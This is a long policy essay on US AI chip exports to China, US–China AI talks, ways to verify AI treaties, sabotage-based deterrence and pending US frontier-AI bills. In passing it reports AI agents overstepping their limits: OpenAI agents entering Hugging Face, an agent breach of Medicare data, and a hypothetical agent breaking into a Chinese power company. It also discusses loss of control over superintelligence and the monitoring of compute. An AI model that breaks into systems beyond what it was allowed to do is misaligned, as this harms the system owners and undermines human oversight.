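US policy on selling AI chips to China has been erratic since 2025, which suggests that rivalry with China does not reliably make the American government strict. If it did, the chip trade should show it, because China badly wants the chips, the United States controls the supply of the best ones, and their importance is clear without any theory of superintelligence.

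Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang spent much of 2025 arguing that the company should be able to sell in China. He told reporters that US export controls had not slowed China's progress and that Chinese customers would refuse weakened chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). That December, after months of his lobbying, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the government. The rule that followed in January required a third-party review and tied the number of chips to Nvidia's American sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

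*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But the approvals are hard to reconcile with the race argument. If a shortage of chips is keeping China behind, selling it several hundred thousand would probably shrink the American lead more than a two-week safety test would.

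The administration's defenders say that selling chips is a way to compete. They argue that customers who build on American chips tend to stay with American technology, and that a ban leaves the market to Huawei. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a law that treated commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. His example is a fair warning that export controls can push foreign companies away from American products. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Export controls and approvals were both in effect during that period, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from the ban and how much from China's own drive for self-sufficiency.

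Enforcement has been a separate problem. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's major customers. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He later acknowledged an affair with her. Few of the many accusations in the story have led to findings.

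| Claim | What was established by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Smugglers took computers with Nvidia chips into China | Huang acknowledged it to the Senate |
| Megaspeed was involved in smuggling | Unproven. The Justice Department is investigating, and Nvidia says it has found no proof |
| Nvidia knowingly let chips go to China | Huang denies it, and no authority has found that it did |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | The Justice Department had reached no conclusion in November. China denies it |
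| Nvidia's lawyers got Commerce to drop its Megaspeed investigation | Commerce passed the case to the Justice Department after they made contact. It says it followed proper procedure |

A government preoccupied with competing with China should have acted faster against Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said this was because someone had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, until 23 November 2026, more than three weeks after the newspaper story and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

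Huang resigned on 12 November as Nvidia's board reportedly prepared to remove him. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors to do so. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang told senators he didn't believe Trump expected anything in return. He also said he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. None of this proves that Nvidia bought its export policy, and Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the gifts or the lobbying changed a decision. But a board is a forum in Bovens's sense, and the president pressed this one to reverse its judgement while his Justice Department was investigating one of Nvidia's major customers.

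Congress reacted by getting tougher. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had persuaded it to strip a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. This time, the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees agreed to attach three chip bills, according to people who spoke to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres.
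- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict the chipmaking equipment they sell to China, and would let the United States impose controls on foreign companies if negotiations failed.

The bills had not become law by 4 December, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had suggested changes to the bills but had not endorsed them.

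Competition with China has been used to argue both for selling it chips and for banning those sales, depending on who was speaking and how much political trouble Nvidia was in, so it does not settle how strict the government should be. The three chip bills show that many of the politicians who talk about a race will accept costly rules for an American company, but they accept them because the rules slow China. None of the bills would require OpenAI or Anthropic to test a model or report an escape.

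The industry's warnings about cost also deserve some suspicion. Nvidia and other companies in its industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install Nvidia software that can track where its chips are.

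## Could rival powers agree on limits and check them?

Each government would have less reason to fear slowing down alone if it could verify that the other's developers were following the same rule. By early December 2026, the United States and China had neither an agreed limit nor a way to verify compliance, but they had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

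### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump's state visit to China in May, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in New York in September. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that they held it as part of their regular trade negotiations, so the officials who discuss AI accidents also negotiate tariffs.

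Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two presidents agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The table compares the two governments' accounts of that visit and of the Shenzhen meeting in November. The American account comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and from officials' remarks. The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the summary of the September talks in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), and Global Times' report on Shenzhen, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

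| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term both leaders accepted | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits, next by November | The same, next in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| Purpose, September | Diplomacy that must not "drift toward global governance" | Jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI |
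| Purpose, November | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | More coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |
| Military use | Humans must take part in major decisions, according to Bessent | No specific limit on military systems |

China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" for the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own. The two governments differ more seriously over purpose. China's statements leave room for joint rules, at least on paper, while the Trump administration has ruled them out. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" because America led by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Epoch estimated the average lead at seven months.

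Bessent came closest to discussing what developers should do. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri calls for the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Sharing test methods could lead to that discussion, but neither government has proposed making the tests compulsory.

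Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The meeting's main result on AI seems to be a spoken understanding about its use in war. Bessent said afterwards that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version permits much more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither version appeared in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in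 2024, that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.

The US and China set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, no agreed definition of an incident was publicly known. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Why an alert channel is not a limit

A government can use the channel to warn its rival that something has gone wrong, but the warning does not stop a developer from training a larger model or repeating the same unsafe test the next day. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither government gave up any missiles under that agreement.

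The hotline was still worth having, and an AI channel could be too. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese security officials would see an intruder from the United States and might reasonably suspect the American government. A quick call from Washington explaining the accident could stop them from retaliating if they believed it, but they might not, because a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident.

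The call also depends on the American government knowing about the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly three months to find the breach and tell Australia. No federal statute on frontier AI requires an American developer to tell its own government about such a case, so Washington could miss an incident that Beijing had already noticed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A reasonable threshold for using it would be any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's systems.

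A larger forum would not solve this. On 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, which no other international body can do. But the United States and China are permanent members, so either can veto a limit on itself.

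### What inspectors would have to find

Governments could limit model releases, the size of training runs, the use of data centres or the number of chips anyone holds. Releases are the easiest to check, because a foreign government can use a public model itself, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. But a limit on releases would not have covered most of last summer's problems.

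Large training runs need many chips running for months. The table shows estimates of how many, assuming Nvidia H100 chips that each have a capacity of about 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of that capacity and use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 operations (California's threshold) | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
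| 10^25 (the EU's threshold for systemic risk) | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 (the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example treaty) | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The largest of these training runs uses as much electricity as a small city and would be hard to hide, but the smallest would fit into an ordinary office building. A strict treaty that covers small runs is therefore much harder to police than a lenient one that covers only large runs. But a lenient treaty becomes less useful over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the result of a 10^26-operation run with an eighth of the computing power two years later. The treaty's limit would have to keep falling to cover such runs, which inspectors would find harder to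 detect as they got smaller.

Small errors also matter when counting chips. If a register listed 99% of a million H100s, the 10,000 missing chips would be enough to finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about a month. Real records are much worse. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

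### Four ways of checking

The time a chip takes to reply to a trusted server could help to prove where it is. The server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can be no more than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but can't make it look closer. With enough servers, an inspector could tell that a chip sold to Singapore was no longer there.

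These checks don't show what a chip is computing, and they miss chips that are switched off, disconnected from the network or not built to respond. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The checks would also reveal the location of data centres, some of them military. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a system that only an American company understood, so both governments would have to examine the design.

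Inspections could show what the chips do. Yonadav Shavit set out a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. During training, each chip regularly stores a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits the developer to that version without revealing it.
2. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training, including the data and the code.
3. The inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts and check that the results match the fingerprints.
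4. They compare the total amount of recorded work with what the chips could have done in that time, to see whether any is missing.

If a developer had faked 5% of the record, inspectors who reran 60 parts chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. But they would be handling the developer's most valuable secrets. To protect those secrets, they could do the reruns on a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that reports only whether the results match, though a flaw in it could leak a frontier model to a rival. Training is also getting harder to tell from ordinary use, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and most of that work looks like answering customers' requests.

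*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is the most thorough recent study of such methods. It proposes six layers of checks. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people. The layers are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but they warn that many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against serious attack.

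Inspections are also limited to known sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons in secret, partly at a complex they had been visiting for years. Finding undeclared data centres is mainly a job for intelligence agencies, which can use satellite images to spot construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and spies to track chip purchases. The agencies would probably notice a new site that drew 45 megawatts, but could miss a few hundred chips in a warehouse, or a training run split between several small sites. They also can't easily show their evidence without exposing how they got it. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles, but did not publicly name the missile until 2017.

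A whistleblower can tell inspectors things that other checks cannot reveal, such as whether managers meant to break the rules and where they hid the evidence. Large projects involve many people, any of whom might talk. But a small, loyal team may keep quiet, and teams will get smaller if AI does more of the research. An informant can also lie or give away trade secrets. Legal protection for whistleblowers would be uneven. California's SB 53 shields employees who report to the authorities, but a Chinese engineer who spoke to a foreign inspector could face espionage charges.

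### What arms control suggests

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of signing a treaty before agreeing how to verify it. It opened for signature in 1972 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments got a clear picture of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. Countries negotiated for years over adding inspections to the treaty, but in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American companies and biodefence work. AI companies could make both arguments against inspections of data centres.

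Nuclear treaties show that enemies can accept a lot of inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other, because they could count missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, and they carried out 328 in total.

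Inspections can show whether the other side is cheating, but they did not save these agreements when relations got worse or a new government no longer wanted them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 over the Russian missile. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, but Trump withdrew in 2018 because he thought the terms were bad.

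AI differs from missiles in several ways, most of which make limits harder to agree on or check. The chips that can train a dangerous model can also serve a hospital, and private companies, not governments, own most of them. A thief who steals a model can copy it without limit. Timing may be the most important difference, because hiding a few extra warheads gains a country little and inspectors have months to find them. If an intelligence explosion is possible, one hidden training run might decide the outcome before inspectors could report it.

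AI differs from biological weapons in two more encouraging ways. The most advanced chips are made in a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, so new chips are much easier to count than cultures of bacteria. Each government also has reason to fear its own developers' accidents as well as its rival's strength, so it might keep some limits even if it suspected the rival of cheating. The two-government game implies this when each reckless country adds its own danger.

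### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one country built superintelligence first, it might use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of it. Other powers would find either outcome intolerable, so they would try to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training or damage its equipment. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. A government that expected this would not try to build superintelligence.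 Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because data centres are large, vulnerable and hard to hide.

The threat works only if each side finds out about the other's project in time and can set it back by more than a few weeks. Each must also believe that the other would attack, and know roughly which conduct would provoke it.

Critics doubt all of these. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may be unable to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. They could miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. AI also improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to act, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A damaged project can restart from copies of its models stored elsewhere. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could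 also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

The strategy addresses some of these problems. It treats fully automated AI research as the conduct that would most alarm a rival. Large AI companies employ many people and have weak security, so spies should learn a good deal. Governments could reduce the risk of war by explaining in advance how they would respond to each step, and by building data centres far from cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence has never needed a perfectly clear line, and that states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even without a written doctrine.

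That last reply is more persuasive as a description of how states behave than as a plan. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could only infer how much AI had contributed to the company's acceleration, and a foreign spy would usually know less. Last summer's incidents complicate the plan further, because an escaped American AI agent inside a Chinese network would look much like the first stage of sabotage. The plan would also do little to hold developers to account in Bovens's sense, because it supplies a consequence without giving the developer a forum in which to explain itself. It may work best as a reason to negotiate, since two governments that fear sabotage would both gain from inspections that could show there was nothing to attack.

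Wang has since become more pessimistic. In an essay published on 22 November, he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, VOA reported. If he is right, a government would have to worry about losing control of a superintelligence it built itself, as well as about a rival building one first.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a rupture between China and the United States. Xi raised it again in Shenzhen, urging Washington to avoid "major disruptions" to relations. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change and drugs. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China seems to regard such talks as favours it can withdraw, so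 it is most likely to suspend them when tensions are high and the talks are most needed.

The AI dialogue has the same weakness. It is part of trade negotiations, so even a quarrel over rare earths could interrupt it, and the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Giving the incident channel its own staff and agreeing to keep it open during disputes would help a little.

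A military crisis would weaken a limit on AI development more than it would a phone line between the two governments. Both would want the strongest models for intelligence and cyber defence, and neither would welcome the other's inspectors. Fighting could also stop production at the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, which would make each side value its existing chips even more. Monitoring devices could keep working after the inspectors left. A government could unplug them, but the other side would notice and at least have a warning.

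### Whether a treaty would reach the companies

The Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all are present, before it could bind the United States or its companies. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Even a ratified treaty may not be enforceable in American courts, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no domestic force until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

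The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, shows what such a law might contain. Congress passed it in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the treaty. It created criminal penalties and a procedure for getting a warrant when a company refused an inspection. It also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Those exceptions weakened the treaty, and an AI treaty would probably include similar ones.

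The Chinese government could more easily compel its companies to comply, since it already decides which chatbots may be offered to the public, but it would have difficulty convincing foreigners that it had done so. Foreigners could more easily trust the US government's compliance, because American courts, journalists and employees would probably expose a government that ignored its own treaty. But no American statute clearly lets an official make OpenAI or Anthropic admit a foreign inspector, so Congress would have to pass one.

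## Do accidents and elections lead to binding law?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written many bills on frontier AI but passed none. Supporters of binding rules hope that the summer's break-ins and the Democrats' victory in November will change that. Some past disasters led to strict laws, but Congress did little after others that were much worse than these break-ins.

### How a disaster becomes a law

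In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in and around the American government to find out why some subjects reach the top of its agenda. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate processes. Officials notice problems, specialists draft and revise proposals, and elections or shifts in public mood change what politicians want. When all three coincide, a law becomes possible for a while, and Kingdon called this a policy window. The window closes when news coverage fades, sympathetic officials leave, or Congress does something small and feels that it has dealt with the matter. People rarely have time to write a good bill after the window opens, so those who succeed usually have one already.

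Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open these windows in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that causes harm or points to greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. An industry has trouble playing down something that everybody has just seen. But Birkland also found that disasters need advocates to change policy. Earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals to offer.

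Their work suggests that a disaster is most likely to produce a law if a bill already exists, the public knows whom to blame, and an organised group is pushing for action.

The 1962 drug law is a good example of an accident leading to binding law. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, mainly its prices, and in June 1962 a Senate committee gutted his bill. On 15 July The Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress revived the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it 87 days after the story.

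The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and a 1938 law already required evidence of safety. Congress passed a bill it had been considering before the disaster, and the bill was only partly about the disaster. It also dropped Kefauver's measures on prices, since there was no new reason to support them after thalidomide.

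The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability for about 14 years, largely over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. After the spill, Congress left the state laws in place, raised the limits on what shipowners had to pay, and required new tankers to have double hulls. No member of either chamber voted against the final bill. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican facing a Democratic Congress, signed it in August 1990, 17 months after the accident.

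The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 was deadlier than the Exxon Valdez spill and released more than ten times as much oil. BP was an obvious culprit. In July the House passed a drilling safety bill by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it, and Republicans won the House that November. Pressure for a new law eased because the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 already made BP pay for the clean-up, the company promised $20 billion for victims, and the Interior Department reorganised the regulator without waiting for Congress. There had also been no safety bill with broad support before the blowout. The main law that followed, in 2012, divided much of the fine money among the Gulf states.

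Three famous cases suggest that whether a disaster leads to a law depends less on the size of the disaster than on what Congress had already prepared. They can't show how often disasters lead to laws.

### The window in 2026

This time Congress already had a draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, five weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. They then split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The part on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted the agents were its own.

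*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that eleven bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. (Another passage in the article implies that only some of the eleven went to that committee.) The FRONTIER Act was not among the eleven and was still waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called it "a frustratingly slow process", hoped for a hearing there in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

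The Senate was no faster. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had their own proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. The Senate did advance one AI measure, voting 73 to 25 on 9 November to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres.

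Although Congress had a bill and the public had a culprit, the incidents were weak focusing events. Nobody was hurt, and there were no photographs like those of the thalidomide babies or of seabirds covered in oil. Except at Hugging Face, the companies mostly learned of the incidents first and announced them weeks or months later, which gave the companies some control over how the incidents were presented.

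Support was also less organised than it looked. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that when the June draft appeared, the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Since the election, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors have to start again.

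### What the proposals would do

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the main proposals. Its details here come from the bill text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and from its sponsors' explanation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The other proposals are drafts, outlines or bills that lawyers have summarised, mainly in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

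| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcer | Stop power | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Publish model reports and report incidents; larger developers also follow a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor | Commerce Department; US and state attorneys general | Commerce can halt training, release or internal use | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents for catastrophic risk | In committee |
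| FRONTIER Act, revised | Wider incident reporting; audits of AI that builds better AI | No change reported | No change reported | Displaces only weaker state rules | Trahan is redrafting it; Obernolte has not agreed |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, admit outside evaluators | Commerce Department | Commerce can ask a federal judge to halt a model | Overrides some state rules | Private draft sent to members of Congress |
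| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Meet federal safety standards, pass an independent audit before release, report incidents | A federal standards institute would write the standards | Unclear | Unclear | Outline of principles |
| CLAIM Act | Pay for harm if a person who acted as the AI did would have broken the law | Courts | None reported | Leaves it in place | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down | Department of Homeland Security | Its Secretary can order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents | Unclear | Lieu plans to push it in 2027 |

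The FRONTIER Act's stop power covers training and internal use, which Europe's does not. But the Commerce Secretary could use it only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of weapon, crime or escape. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

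The reporting duty is much broader. Loss of control over a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was injured, whereas California's SB 53 requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Medicare breach, if the agent ran on a large enough model. But the Secretary could not plausibly have claimed that the agent, which was researching skin medicines, was about to kill 50 people. The bill gives regulators few options for cases between these two, in which they might want to suspend one kind of test until the developer had fixed it.

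Several smaller provisions could weaken the bill in practice:

- The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed verifier. Its job is to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that promises to cure cancer could defend a lot of risk under that test.
- Commerce may raise the computing threshold that decides which models the law covers, but the text gives it no power to lower it, so dangerous models could slip below the line as training becomes more efficient.
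- The official in charge would be an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. The Senate would not vote on the appointment.
- Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

The licensing rules are better because they give a verifier a reason to be strict, even though the developer hires it. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the fault and the developer had ignored it.

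Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge before halting a model, while the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce act first and defend its decision afterwards. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, having lost 18 days of business because of a Commerce Department letter in June, but there is still a case for its version. A judge can respond within hours in an emergency, and using a new stop power against a president's critic would quickly discredit it. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent such misuse by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as export control, might still be able to avoid that procedure.

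Congress is stuck on whether federal law should override stricter state rules, as it once was over oil spills. Trahan's revision would leave those rules in place, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats would like the revised bill better, but it may lose the Republican votes that made it promising. In the oil spill dispute, supporters of state law won after the Exxon Valdez spill because hardly anyone in Congress still wanted to vote against an oil spill bill.

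### What the voters decided

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterms of 3 November. After a Minnesota recount was settled on 3 December, CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* puts them at 260 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Republicans are favoured to win both Louisiana runoffs on 12 December. No party has held 260 House seats since 1993.

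AI helped Democrats win the House, but it wasn't the main reason. Voters were angry about high prices and the war with Iran and worried about corruption, according to *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% said they would oppose one in their community. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

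These are large numbers, but voters may oppose a data centre because it could raise their electricity bills, and have no opinion about independent audits or rogue agents. It is also easy to tell a pollster that an issue is "major". The most encouraging poll for supporters of safety rules is an Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026, in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Republican figure matters most because the missing votes in Congress will have to come from Republicans.

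### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit carries a Bloomberg report on the contest, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

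| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Best-known success | Defeat of Alex Bores in a New York primary | Election of Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, both authors of state AI laws |
| Best-known failure | Loss of Darline Graham, a Republican, in South Carolina's Senate race | $15 million spent on Bores |

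Leading the Future's better win rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. The crypto industry also raises its win rate by backing likely winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI groups mostly avoided close general elections, which had received 5% of their direct spending by late October, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises.

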